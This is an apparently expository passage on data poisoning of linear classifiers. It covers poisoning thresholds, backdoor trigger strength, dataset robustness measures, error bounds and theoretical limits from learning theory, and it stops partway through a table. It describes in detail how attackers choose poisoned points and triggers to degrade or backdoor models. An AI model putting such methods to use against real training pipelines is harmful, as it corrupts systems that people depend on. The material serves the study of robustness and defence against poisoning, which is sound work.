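Lu and colleagues tested their threshold, τ, on an artificial dataset with four clusters of points in two dimensions. They chose target models that misclassified every point. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% when the poisoning ratio was at or above τ, but not when it was below. On Gaussian data with ten features, the attack did about as much damage as the target model once the ratio passed the threshold.

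A threshold for one target does not limit the damage from all attacks. When Lu and colleagues attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, reaching their target required more poison than clean data (τ = 1.15). Adding 3% poison aimed at that target still lowered accuracy by 23 points. When they limited the poisoned pixels to the range of the clean images, accuracy fell by about 11 points.

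### What if the classes differ in size or spread?

Theorem 5.3 also assumes classes of equal size and variance. Suya and colleagues say that different variances would only complicate the proof, and the derivation does carry over. But equal classes give the victim an advantage that many real tasks lack. When the classes are equal, the boundary learned from clean data is also the one with the lowest error, so small shifts add almost no error.

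Suppose instead that class −1 makes up 80% of the data, with class means of −1 and 1 and σ = 1. Minimising the hinge loss on clean data then puts the boundary at 0.84, where the error is 11.36%. The boundary with the fewest errors is at 0.69. Adding 3% poison that pushes the boundary further from this optimum moves it to 0.95 and raises the error to 11.66%. This increase of 0.30 points is small but more than four times the increase for balanced classes. Poison that pushes the other way would lower the error to 11.22%.

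Unequal variances have a similar effect, because different boundaries again minimize the hinge loss and the number of errors. The balanced case therefore understates how much an attacker can gain from a small shift. It still gives the right order of magnitude here, and the large damage comes from the flip.

### What changes in many dimensions?

Real inputs have hundreds or thousands of features, and the attacker can use them all at once. Part of the one-dimensional argument still applies. Suppose the two classes are the same size and each feature has its own allowed range. The attacker puts half of the poison at one point, labeled +1, and half at another, labeled −1. At zero weights, the clean data's pull on each weight is proportional to the difference between the class means for that feature. The attacker can cancel this pull if the two poisoned points differ in each feature by 1/ε times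 as much as the class means do, in the opposite direction.

With 3% poison, this attack works if every feature's allowed range is at least 33 times the difference between its class means. Training with a small weight penalty then sets all the weights to zero, so the predictions no longer depend on the input. The argument also applies to data that isn't Gaussian. In an image task, a single pixel blocks this attack if its average brightness differs between the classes by more than 3% of the allowed range. Other attacks remain possible, since the attacker can cause errors without cancelling every weight.

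Extra features can also make a model fragile in ways that an example with one feature cannot show. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) trained linear classifiers on random features of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images while an attacker controlled at most 1% of the contributions to training. Adding features helped at first, but the models with the most features did very badly, even though the training procedure discarded extreme contributions. The attacker sent false updates directly to the model instead of adding data points, so the results may overstate what poisoned data can do.

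The most detailed exact results for high-dimensional data concern backdoors. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) began with a simplified case, regression on random data without real classes. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) then analysed two Gaussian classes in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of training examples. The attacker takes a fraction of the training examples from class −1, adds the same trigger to each and changes their labels to +1. The trigger's strength, α, determines how far these examples move from the clean data.

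In the one-dimensional model, moving poison further out can only help the attacker. But Flynn and colleagues found that clean accuracy rises as the trigger's strength, α, increases. With unlimited data, the poisoned model approaches the model trained without the poisoned examples as α grows without limit.

The difference comes from the direction in which the poison moves. Flynn and colleagues assume a trigger perpendicular to the line between the class means, which is roughly true of a small patch in the corner of an image. The model can then fit the poisoned examples by putting a little weight on the trigger, without changing the weights that separate the classes. With only one feature, there is no perpendicular direction, so the model can fit distant mislabelled points only by no longer fitting the clean ones.

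A stronger trigger does not always make the backdoor itself more effective either. For a model trained with squared loss, the weight on the trigger follows the formula

Aα/(B + Cα²),

where A, B and C depend on the data and the amount of poison. The weight is small for weak triggers, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls again, because a very strong trigger needs only a little weight to produce the right score. If the attacker can use only a fixed, modest trigger once the model is in use, training with too strong a trigger lowers the attack success rate. The attack works best along the direction in which the clean data vary least.

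Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on small colour photographs from two classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Logistic regression closely followed the theory. They traced the effect on clean accuracy to noise from the limited training set. This noise made up about 20% of the variance in the model's scores. A weak trigger leaves the poisoned examples looking much like class −1, so their false labels cancel part of the useful signal while the noise remains. This effect does not appear in a calculation that assumes unlimited data.

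*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses a similar Gaussian model and describes the trade-off between trigger strength and poisoned fraction as a power law. The flip in one dimension also follows a power law, since the required distance is proportional to 1/ε. But only distance along the direction that separates the classes contributes to the flip. An attacker who can place points far out in some other direction may be able to plant a backdoor with little harm to clean accuracy.

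## Which properties of a real dataset go with the damage?

In the Gaussian model, the damage depends on the distance between the class means, the spread within each class and the width of the attacker's range. A dataset of emails, each described by thousands of word counts, has no single distance or width of this kind. But a linear classifier turns each input x into one number, w·x, so Suya and colleagues measure the same three quantities on these numbers, with w fixed at the clean model's weights.

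### From many features to one score

The projected separability, Sep, is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. The projected standard deviation, SD, measures the spread of scores within the classes and is the square root of the average of the two class variances, weighted by class size. The projected constraint size, Size, is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that points in the constraint set C can have. In the Gaussian model with w = 1, these three quantities are γ2 − γ1, σ and 2u.

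Suppose a spam filter counts only the words "prize" and "meeting". Three spam emails contain "prize" 2, 2 and 4 times and "meeting" 1, 0 and 1 times. Three legitimate emails have the same counts with the two words swapped. A linear SVM with a tiny weight penalty gives "prize" a weight of 1 and "meeting" a weight of −1, with a bias of zero. The spam emails score 1, 2 and 3, and the legitimate ones score −1, −2 and −3.

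The class averages are 2 and −2, so Sep is 4. The variance within each class is 2/3, so SD is about 0.82. If an email may contain each word up to four times, the possible scores run from −4 to 4, and Size is 8.

Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten would multiply all three numbers by ten without changing any prediction. Suya and colleagues therefore compare datasets using two ratios, Sep/SD and Sep/Size, which are 4.9 and 0.5 in this example. They expect robust datasets to have high values of both. In their conference slides, they explain that a low Sep/SD means more points lie near the boundary, where a small shift can misclassify them. A low Sep/Size means the attacker has more room to move the boundary.

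When each feature has its own allowed range, Size is the sum of these ranges, each multiplied by the absolute value of the feature's weight. Features that are useless for the task can therefore make Size much larger. Suppose the filter also counts 100 words that are equally common in both classes, and chance patterns in the training data give each word a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an email may contain each of these words up to four times, they add 40 to Size and nothing to Sep, so Sep/Size falls from 0.5 to 0.08.

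Steinhardt and colleagues had already attributed the vulnerability of the IMDB film reviews to the many words in them that are irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. These words enlarge the set of allowed points without moving the classes further apart. With 3% poison, their attack raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23%, even though the poisoned reviews had to get past a filter that knew the true average of each class.

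### An upper limit on the damage

Theorem 5.7 of Suya and colleagues gives an upper limit on the final error for data of any distribution. For the hinge loss, the error under the optimal attack is at most

L(clean model) + ε(1 + Size),

where L(clean model) is the clean model's average loss on clean data. The argument has four steps:

1. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model's error is at most its average loss on clean data.
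2. Losses are never negative, so adding ε times the model's average loss on the poison cannot make this number smaller.
3. Training selects the model with the smallest total loss on the clean and poisoned data. The poisoned model's total is therefore no higher than the clean model's total on the same data.
4. The clean model's loss on a poisoned point is at most 1 + Size, as long as its boundary lies within the range of allowed scores. This holds whenever the constraint set includes clean points on both sides of the boundary.

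In the two-word example, the clean model has no loss on clean data. If the six emails are representative of a large dataset, the theorem limits the error to 0.03 × 9, or 27%, at a poisoning ratio of 3%. The limit can be tightened to 15% because the boundary lies in the middle of the range, so no score is further than 4 from zero. If emails could contain each word 20 times, Size would be 40 and the theorem would give a limit of 123%, which rules nothing out.

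A low limit proves that a task is robust, but a damaging attack may not exist even when the limit is high. Sep and SD affect the limit through the clean loss. When the classes are far apart and have little spread, few clean points lie close enough to the boundary to have any loss.

The theorem contains Size rather than the ratio Sep/Size. Suya and colleagues do not extend the earlier calculation for Gaussian classes with free weights, but doing so gives a reason to expect the ratio to matter. Suppose the two classes are equally large. The attacker gives half of the poison the highest possible score and the label −1, and the other half the lowest possible score and the label +1.

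As we move the weights a small step from zero towards the clean model's weights, the clean loss falls at a rate of Sep/2 and the poison's contribution to the loss rises at a rate of ε · Size/2. When Sep/Size is below ε, the total loss therefore rises. In that case, no model that weighs the features in the same proportions as the clean model fits the combined data better than a model that ignores its input. Training may still find a useful model with different proportions, so a Sep/Size below ε is a warning sign but doesn't guarantee failure.

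### How well do the measures match the damage?

Suya and colleagues calculated both ratios on clean test data. Their main results use only the test points that the clean model classifies correctly, but they also report results for all test points. The table shows both versions for the SVM, along with the increase in error, in percentage points, at a poisoning ratio of 3%.

| Dataset | Error increase | Sep/SD, correct points | Sep/SD, all points | Sep/Size, correct points | Sep/Size, all points |
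|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 5.58 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 6.70 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | 1.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 3.71 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 4.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 19.1 (with defences) | 2.57 | 1.95 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 33.1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

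The datasets that poisoning damages most have the lowest ratios. Both ratios also fit the comparison between Enron and Filtered Enron, where the base error is misleading. The ratios and the damage are almost the same for the two versions.

Neither ratio alone correctly ranks all the datasets by damage. Dogfish has a higher Sep/SD than MNIST 4–9 but suffers slightly more damage, which fits its lower Sep/Size. IMDB has a much lower Sep/Size than Enron but suffers less damage, which might be due to its higher Sep/SD or to the defences in the IMDB experiment.

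Sep/Size tracks the damage most closely when it is computed over all test points. It then ranks the datasets in exactly the order of their error increases for both the SVM and logistic regression, if IMDB is left out and ties are ignored. Only the text datasets have Sep/Size values below the 3% poisoning ratio, the level at which the clean model's weights stop being worthwhile in the calculation above.

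Poisoning does not reverse the text classifiers' predictions, although the simplest Gaussian model would lead us to expect it. The poisoned Enron model has an error of 34.8%. In Steinhardt and colleagues' version of the training data, 30% of the emails are spam, so a filter that let every email through would be wrong about 30% of the time on a similar mix. The poisoned model is slightly worse than that filter, but it is still right about 65% of the time.

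The table also has fewer independent datasets than rows, since two rows are versions of Enron and three are pairs of digits from the same collection of images. The emails have low values on both measures and the easiest digit pairs have high values on both, so we can hardly tell from this comparison which measure matters more.

In an additional test on the ten-digit version of MNIST, the learner trains one linear model per digit to separate it from the other nine. Suya and colleagues compared each digit with every other digit separately and kept the lowest ratios, because an attacker may concentrate on the weakest pair.

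| Classifier for all ten digits | Base error | Final error | Lowest Sep/SD | Lowest Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 7.4% | 15.4% | 2.23 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.7% | 30.6% | 1.15 | 0.02 |

The ratios are well below those of the robust digit pairs, and the damage is greater, with increases of 8.0 and 22.9 points. The robustness of the sixes and nines therefore does not extend to handwritten digits in general. The two classifiers are harder to compare with each other, because Suya and colleagues took the final errors from earlier experiments and a defence protected the SVM.

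### What happens when the dataset is changed on purpose?

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so a correlation across them cannot show that a low Sep/SD or Sep/Size causes the damage. Suya and colleagues therefore changed MNIST 1–7 in two ways and attacked it again, still with 3% poison.

In one experiment, the attacker could use pixel values far above the normal maximum of 1. Such images could not occur in practice, but the change did not affect the clean images, the clean model, its 1.2% base error or its Sep/SD of 6.25.

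| Allowed pixel values | Sep/Size | Error increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 0 to 7 | 0.03 | 9.8 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

The additional damage must come from the attacker's wider range, since nothing else changed. We could have predicted the direction of the effect without an experiment, because the wider range still allows every poisoned image that the narrow one does. But the experiment also shows that the effect is large, since widening the range tenfold turns one of the most robust datasets into a clearly vulnerable one.

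The damage grows steadily, by 1.0 to 1.9 points for each unit added to the range, without a sudden jump like the one in the Gaussian model with fixed weights. With pixel values up to 5, the digits have the same Sep/Size as Dogfish and almost the same error increase, but this match is less impressive because the Dogfish result is uncertain.

In the other experiment, Suya and colleagues tried to lower Sep/SD. They took the 3% of correctly classified images closest to the clean model's boundary, copied them up to ten times, and replaced the correctly classified images furthest from the boundary with the copies. This made borderline images more common while keeping the base error between 1.0% and 1.4%.

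| Copies of each borderline image | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Error increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 5.78 | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 5.48 | 0.19 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 5.02 | 0.17 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 4.62 | 0.13 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 0.12 | 8.1 |

Sep/Size fell along with Sep/SD, because changing the images also changed the clean model's weights and the distance between the average scores. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of Sep/SD, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge.

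The pixel experiment can help separate the two effects. When the wider pixel range lowered Sep/Size to 0.12 and left Sep/SD unchanged, the error increase rose by only 1.2 points. When the copied images lowered Sep/Size to the same value and also lowered Sep/SD, the error increase rose by 5.7 points. If the effect of Sep/Size is about the same in both experiments, most of the extra damage in the second must have another cause, most likely the lower Sep/SD.

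However, Suya and colleagues put copies of borderline images into the test set as well as the training set. With more copies in the test set, the same boundary shift across those images causes more test errors. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from a harder test rather than a larger change in the model.

The first copy also raised the error increase from 2.4 to 4.4 points, a surprisingly large effect given that both ratios changed only a little. Sep and SD summarise whole classes, so they can fail to reflect a change in the small share of points near the boundary. A dataset could have a high Sep/SD and still contain a cluster of borderline cases that would be misclassified after a modest shift.

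Experiments with artificial data provide further evidence that separation matters. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) varied the separation between the classes and the share of wrong labels, generated ten datasets from different random seeds, and measured how much poison an attacker needed to make the model fail on chosen groups of points. Groups in less separable datasets were easier to attack. Because the attacks targeted particular groups, the results don't show how much the overall error would rise.

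The size of the effect also differs between datasets. A filter raised Sep/Size on Enron from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD at 1.18, but the attack still added 25.6 points of error. MNIST 1–7 had a similar Sep/Size when its pixel range was doubled, but the attack added only 3.6 points. Evidently, more distance between the classes relative to the space available to the attacker does not make up for a large overlap in the classes' scores.

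Suya and colleagues describe their main result as a correlation. They suspect that the measured properties also cause the differences in damage, because the same properties determine the optimal attack in the Gaussian model and because changing MNIST 1–7 changed its vulnerability. The evidence for causation is strongest for the size of the constraint set, which they varied on its own. For Sep/SD, the evidence comes from the Gaussian theory and from experiments that also changed other things.

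### Why does Adult look both separable and inseparable?

The census dataset Adult has the highest Sep/SD in the table, 9.65, when we count only correctly classified people. When we count everyone, its Sep/SD falls to 1.45, close to Enron's, although poison does ten times as much damage on Enron. The choice makes such a large difference only for Adult, because the clean model misclassifies 21.5% of its test points.

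Suya and colleagues argue that the error increase should be explained using correctly classified points. Poison adds to the error by causing new mistakes, and a point that the clean model already gets wrong cannot become one. They say the ratios track the final error instead when measured on all points. Adult's final error is indeed high, at 24.7%.

This argument is reasonable, but dropping the misclassified points also makes the classes look further apart than they are. In an extreme case, the scores of both classes follow the same bell curve around zero, so the classifier is no better than a coin toss and the true Sep/SD is 0. Keeping only the correct predictions leaves one class with only positive scores and the other with only negative ones. This raises Sep/SD to 2.65, which is higher than the values for Enron and IMDB in the main results.

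The same effect inflates Adult's value but cannot fully explain it. If Adult's scores followed two equal bell curves with a Sep/SD of 1.45, removing the misclassified points would raise the ratio to about 3.0. Adult's value is 9.65, so the correctly classified people in each class must have unusually similar scores.

The choice also affects how strong the overall pattern looks. Without IMDB, the correlation between Sep/SD and the error increase is −0.89 on correctly classified points and −0.71 on all points, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Sep/Size is less sensitive to the choice, since Adult's value, whether 0.33 or 0.18, is well above those of Dogfish and Enron. The attacker's limited room therefore explains Adult's robustness more convincingly than Adult's separation does.

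Adult's position also depends on the learning algorithm. With logistic regression, its Sep/SD on correctly classified points is 4.62, slightly below Dogfish's 5.03, although poisoning adds less error on Adult (2.5 points) than on Dogfish (6.8 points). Both measures use the clean model's weights, so a different loss or weight penalty can change them even if the data stays the same. Suya and colleagues list this as a limitation. Someone who publishes a dataset for many users can't use these ratios to determine whether it is robust for every reasonable learner.

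The ratios also leave out the number of training examples. Biggio and colleagues raised a digit classifier's error to 15–20% with a single mislabelled image, but the classifier had only 100 training images. Their tasks included telling ones from sevens, as in the table, but they used a different attack, so the small training set may not explain the whole difference. Still, it is unsafe to call a pair of digits robust without saying how much clean data the model has.

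### Could a better attack still break MNIST 1–7?

High ratios and weak known attacks suggest that MNIST 1–7 is robust, but they don't prove it. A proof would need a low upper limit on the error under any attack, and the limit that Suya and colleagues calculated is 20.1%, far above the 3.6% that the best known attack reached. An attack that reached the limit would increase the error by 18.9 points, more than six times the poisoning ratio.

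Suya and colleagues obtained the limit by improving on Theorem 5.7, which uses the clean model to limit the damage. The same argument works with any other linear model, so that model's loss on the clean data plus ε times its highest loss on any allowed point is also a valid limit. They searched for the model that gives the lowest limit, using a method similar to one from Steinhardt and colleagues. The program repeatedly finds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the weights to reduce the limit. Suya's team ran it for 30,000 steps with a penalty on large weights.

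The search selected for weights that limit how much damage the attacker can do. Compared with the clean model's weights, the new weights raise Sep/Size from 0.23 to 0.52 on MNIST 1–7 and from 0.05 to 0.19 on Dogfish. Sep/SD is also still higher on MNIST 1–7, at 6.51, than on Dogfish, at 4.43. The difference between these two datasets therefore does not depend on using the clean model's weights, though Suya and colleagues did not report this check for the other datasets.

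Counting loss instead of mistakes can inflate the limit considerably. A model that gave every clean image a score of 0.8 on the correct side would make no mistakes, but its average hinge loss would be 0.2. Some of the loss may also come from the poisoned images, which do not count towards the test error.

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that this kind of search can also produce an attack whose total loss comes close to the limit when the dataset is large. A better search for high-loss poison is therefore unlikely to settle the question. To lower the limit substantially, researchers would need to count mistakes directly, which is much harder to compute. The limit is also approximate, because the calculation uses the training data and assumes the test error is similar. That assumption is doubtful for Dogfish, where the attack overfitted the test images.

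The gap is much smaller when the attacker is more constrained. Steinhardt and colleagues studied an SVM protected by an ideal filter that knows the true average of each class and removes points too far from it. They calculated that 30% poison could raise the error to at most 7% on MNIST 1–7 and 10% on Dogfish, and none of the attacks they tried pushed it above 4%. These limits rely on similar approximations, and no real defender has such a filter. Still, they narrow the search for a devastating attack on MNIST 1–7, which would have to use images that have valid pixel values but lie unusually far from ordinary ones and sevens.

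## How many poisoned samples can any learner tolerate?

The limits in the last section apply to learners that minimise the hinge loss on whatever data they receive. A defender could choose a different algorithm, including one designed to resist poisoning. But some attacks work against every algorithm, because they make the training data for one task look exactly like the data for another.

### The limit on malicious noise

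Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives each training example either from the ordinary source or, with probability η, from an adversary. The adversary chooses both the input and the label, knows the correct rule and the state of the algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The learner tries to keep its error on each class below a target a. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this unless

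η < a/(1 + a).

The result holds for almost any set of candidate rules and for any amount of data or computing time. Here η is the poisoned share of the whole training set. In terms of the poisoning ratio ε, the number of poisoned examples per clean example, the condition is ε < a. With three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones, no learner can guarantee an error below 3% on each class.

The proof uses two tasks that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose newsletters are spam and receipts are legitimate, and each makes up 10% of its class. The rest of each class is easy to recognise. A clean set of 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages then contains 100 newsletters labelled spam and 100 receipts labelled legitimate. The attacker adds 100 newsletters labelled legitimate and 100 receipts labelled spam.

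Now suppose that receipts are spam and newsletters are legitimate, and the attacker does the reverse. The training set is the same, with 100 newsletters and 100 receipts under each label. However the filter classifies newsletters and receipts, it gets 10% of a class wrong in at least one of the two situations. The attacker needed ten poisoned messages per hundred clean ones.

More data cannot remove this limit, and learning takes many more examples as η approaches it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if η is g below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of a/g² + V/g examples. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with p features and a bias, V is p + 1.

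Random errors are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, as long as the flip rate is clearly below one half. The limit above therefore comes from the attacker's freedom to choose the errors.

### Counting mistakes instead of loss

A learner can come close to the limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Suppose one candidate rule is perfect on clean data. It disagrees only with poisoned points, and there are at most ε of those per clean point. With unlimited data, a rule with error e disagrees with at least e examples per clean point, so the chosen rule has an error of at most ε. If the best candidate has an error of e₀ instead of zero, the same argument shows that the chosen rule has an error of at most e₀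 + ε.

With limited data, the learner needs a safety margin. For a finite set of candidate rules, Kearns and Li proved that a learner of this kind reaches a target error of a whenever η, the attacker's share of the training set, is below a/4. For example, if the attacker controls just under 3% of the training set, the error is guaranteed to be below 12%. The number of examples the learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

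Adding 3% poison to Enron raised the SVM's error by 31.9 points. With enough clean emails, a learner that minimised the number of mistakes would end up at most 3 points above the best linear rule, but Enron has too few training emails for this bound to apply. Still, much of the damage in such cases can come from the hinge loss, which penalises points more the farther they are on the wrong side of the boundary, whereas a learner that counts mistakes gives every point the same weight.

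Finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so researchers have looked for faster algorithms, and for these the shape of the data matters. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) compares the noise rates that different methods tolerate while keeping the error below a. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

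| Method | Clean data | Tolerable noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Method based on Kearns and Li | Any distribution | a/p |
| Averaging the examples | Uniform on a sphere | a/√p |
| Minimising the hinge loss | Isotropic log-concave | a²/√p |
| Algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues | Isotropic log-concave | a |

A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as it is for a Gaussian. It is isotropic if it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Increasing the number of features from 100 to 10,000 divides the tolerance of hinge-loss minimisation by ten but leaves the last row unchanged.

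The theorem guarantees that, for small enough a, the algorithm reaches an error of at most a with high probability whenever η < Ca, where the constant C does not depend on the number of features. The theorem proves that C exists but does not give its value, so it cannot be used to calculate the error under a 3% attack.

An attacker can defeat plain hinge-loss minimisation by placing all the poison directly opposite the correct weight vector, much like the attack that reverses the Gaussian classifier. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that works in stages. In each stage, the learner considers only points in a narrow band around the current boundary, reduces the influence of outliers there, and minimises a rescaled hinge loss. Outside the band, the remaining candidate rules assign nearly the same labels, so the learner can ignore those points. Each stage cuts the error by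 a constant factor.

In this result, a plane through the origin divides a single cloud of points into two classes, with no gap between them. A well-designed learner can therefore tolerate poison even when the classes touch, as long as the cloud has a regular shape and a perfect linear rule exists.

### When the attacker knows the test example

Targeted poisoning makes learning harder because the attacker can choose different poison for each test example. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) let the attacker replace b of the N training examples after seeing the test example. They proved that if b grows more slowly than N, for example as √N, any set of rules learnable from clean data remains learnable.

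The learner splits the data into about √(bN) parts, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. With a million examples (N) and 100 replacements (b), it would train 10,000 models on 100 examples each, and the replacements could affect at most 1% of the models. If b grows as √N, more data makes each part larger and the poisoned share of the models smaller.

The guarantee disappears if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues show this with points on two circles, one above the other, where the upper circle is labeled +1 and the lower −1. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the test point and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane fits the altered labels perfectly, so the poisoned data look like clean data from a different task. Any learner that would eventually learn that task misclassifies the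 test point.

Each poisoned model makes errors only on two short arcs, but the attacker can place those arcs around any test point, so almost every prediction is vulnerable. An untargeted attack with the same number of poisoned samples, however, could raise the overall error only by about the poisoned fraction of the training data.

A regular distribution also helps here, but less than it does against untargeted attacks. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere with p features, Gao and colleagues proved that, given enough data, a linear learner can protect all but a fraction of about 5η√p of the test points, where η is the fraction of training data that is poisoned. With 0.1% poison, the exposed share is at most 5% for 100 features and 50% for 10,000. The limit rises because, in many dimensions, most points on a sphere lie close to any plane through its centre.

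In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) found the best achievable error for a fixed poisoned share η. Their learner also takes a vote, but it trains each model on only about 1/(7η) examples. With 1% poison and 10,000 examples, it trains about 700 models on 14 examples each, and the attacker can reach at most one model in seven. Because the parts don't grow with the dataset, the models never learn the fine detail that the attack on the circles imitates. If a perfect rule exists, the error is at most proportional to Vη, and on the hardest distributions no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

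Noisy labels make the problem much harder. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no perfect rule exists, the best learner's error exceeds the best rule's by about √(Vη) in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, where V is the VC dimension and η is the poisoned fraction of the training data. With V = 1 and 1% poison, the excess error is on the order of 10%, compared with 1% when a perfect rule exists.

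A learner also needs randomness to achieve this. Suppose it must predict the next toss of a fair coin from 10,000 earlier tosses. The number of heads will usually be within 100 of 5,000, so if the learner predicts whichever side is in the majority, an attacker who knows the next toss and can alter 100 earlier ones can almost always make it wrong. If the learner instead guesses heads with a probability that changes gradually with the number of heads, altering 100 tosses has only a small effect. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that a suitable learner keeps its guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers in advance.

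Without poison, the corresponding errors are about V/N if a perfect rule exists and √(V/N) if none does. Replacing N with 1/η gives the two limits for poisoned data. In the worst case, an attacker who controls 1% of the data therefore limits the learner to roughly the accuracy it could reach with 100 clean examples, even if the learner has millions.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a similar relation for single predictions. Take a test input whose most likely label is y₀, one of k possible labels. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts y₀ with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. They conjectured that for any learner and any training set of size N, an attacker can reduce the probability of predicting y₀ to 1/k or less by inserting and removing, on average,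 at most order N/n examples.

For instance, if the most data-efficient learner needs 500 clean examples, the lethal dose for a training set of 50,000 is on the order of 100. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data. The conjecture covers only learners that respond to the training data, which excludes a program that always outputs y₀. Voting schemes like those above can tolerate a dose of about this order, so they would be optimal up to a constant factor if the conjecture were true.

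The main argument for it uses the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose two possible tasks require different predictions at x₀, and their data distributions are δ = 0.01 apart. We can then draw examples from the two tasks in pairs so that the two examples differ only 1% of the time.

With n pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most 0.01n, so the probability that a learner outputs a given label can differ between the two tasks by at most 0.01n. To be right 90% of the time in both tasks, a learner must output the first task's label with a probability of at least 90% in the first task and at most 10% in the second. That is a difference of at least 80 percentage points, so 0.01n must be at least 0.8, and the learner needs at least 80 clean examples.

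The attacker can use the same pairs to replace each training example with its partner. This changes only 1% of the examples on average, or 100 in a set of 10,000, and the resulting set has exactly the distribution of the other task. If the two tasks were half as far apart, the minimum number of clean examples would double and the number the attacker changes would halve.

### Matching and memorising

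Wang and colleagues analyzed a task in which the inputs fall into k clusters, each with its own label. The learner can already tell which inputs belong together, as if it had a perfect feature extractor, and only has to match clusters to labels. By their formula, it needs at least 8 examples to reach 90% accuracy with ten classes, and at least 804 with 1,000 classes. The attacker swaps the labels of two classes, which on average means relabeling 20% of the examples with ten classes but only 0.2% with 1,000.

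Pure memorisation is the other extreme, where the label of one input reveals nothing about the label of any other. With 1,000 equally common inputs and ten possible labels, the learner needs about 2,200 examples to have a 90% chance of labelling a given input correctly. The attacker can delete every copy of that input by removing, on average, 0.1% of the data.

In both tasks, one clean example of the right kind determines the prediction, so the number of examples a learner needs is of order k in one task and of order the number of inputs in the other. The conjecture therefore holds for both. The share of the data an attacker must poison also depends heavily on the learner's representation. With 1,000 images in ten classes, an attacker can ruin a prediction with 0.1% of the data if the learner treats the images as unrelated, but the label swap takes 20% if the learner's features group them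 perfectly by class.

### Gaussian classes again

In the third case, k equally large classes follow Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in every direction, and the learner does not know their centres. Let d₁ be the distance from the test input to the nearest class centre and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. The attacker changes examples of the second class until its centre appears closer to the test input than the first one. The share of that class that has to change is the total variation distance between two Gaussians whose centres are d₂ − d₁ apart:

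Δ = 2Φ((d₂ − d₁)/2) − 1.

A later line of the paper omits the division by two, which changes the constants but not the order. Because the second class makes up 1/k of the data, the attack changes a fraction Δ/k of the whole training set. Wang and colleagues also proved that a learner needs at least order k/Δ clean examples.

The earlier one-dimensional example had two classes with means of −1 and 1. For two of its test inputs, the formula gives:

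| Test input | d₁ | d₂ | d₂ − d₁ | Δ | Fraction to change, Δ/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.683 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 4.0% |

Greater separation therefore protects a prediction here, as it does in the analysis of linear classifiers. With a budget of 3%, this attack reaches test inputs up to 0.075. In the earlier example, 3% poison moved the boundary of the SVM with fixed weights by the same distance, but that is a coincidence. For means of −3 and 3, the attack still reaches only 0.075, but the SVM's boundary moved by 0.496.

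The SVM thus loses points that another learner could keep. If a learner put the boundary midway between the two class medians, inserting 3% poison would move it by only about 0.04 in either example.

### Where noisy labels break the rule

The argument from total variation distance gives only a minimum for n, and the true number can be far higher. For example, if one coin lands heads 50.5% of the time and another 49.5%, their distance is again 0.01. The argument shows that telling them apart with 90% reliability takes at least 80 tosses, but it actually takes about 16,400.

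Predicting a coin toss is a very simple classification task with one input and two noisy labels, and a learner can do it by majority vote. The table compares the conjectured dose with the number of labels an attacker would have to change to overturn the majority in a million tosses.

| Chance of heads | Clean tosses needed, n | N/n | Labels to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 163 | 6,100 | 50,000 |
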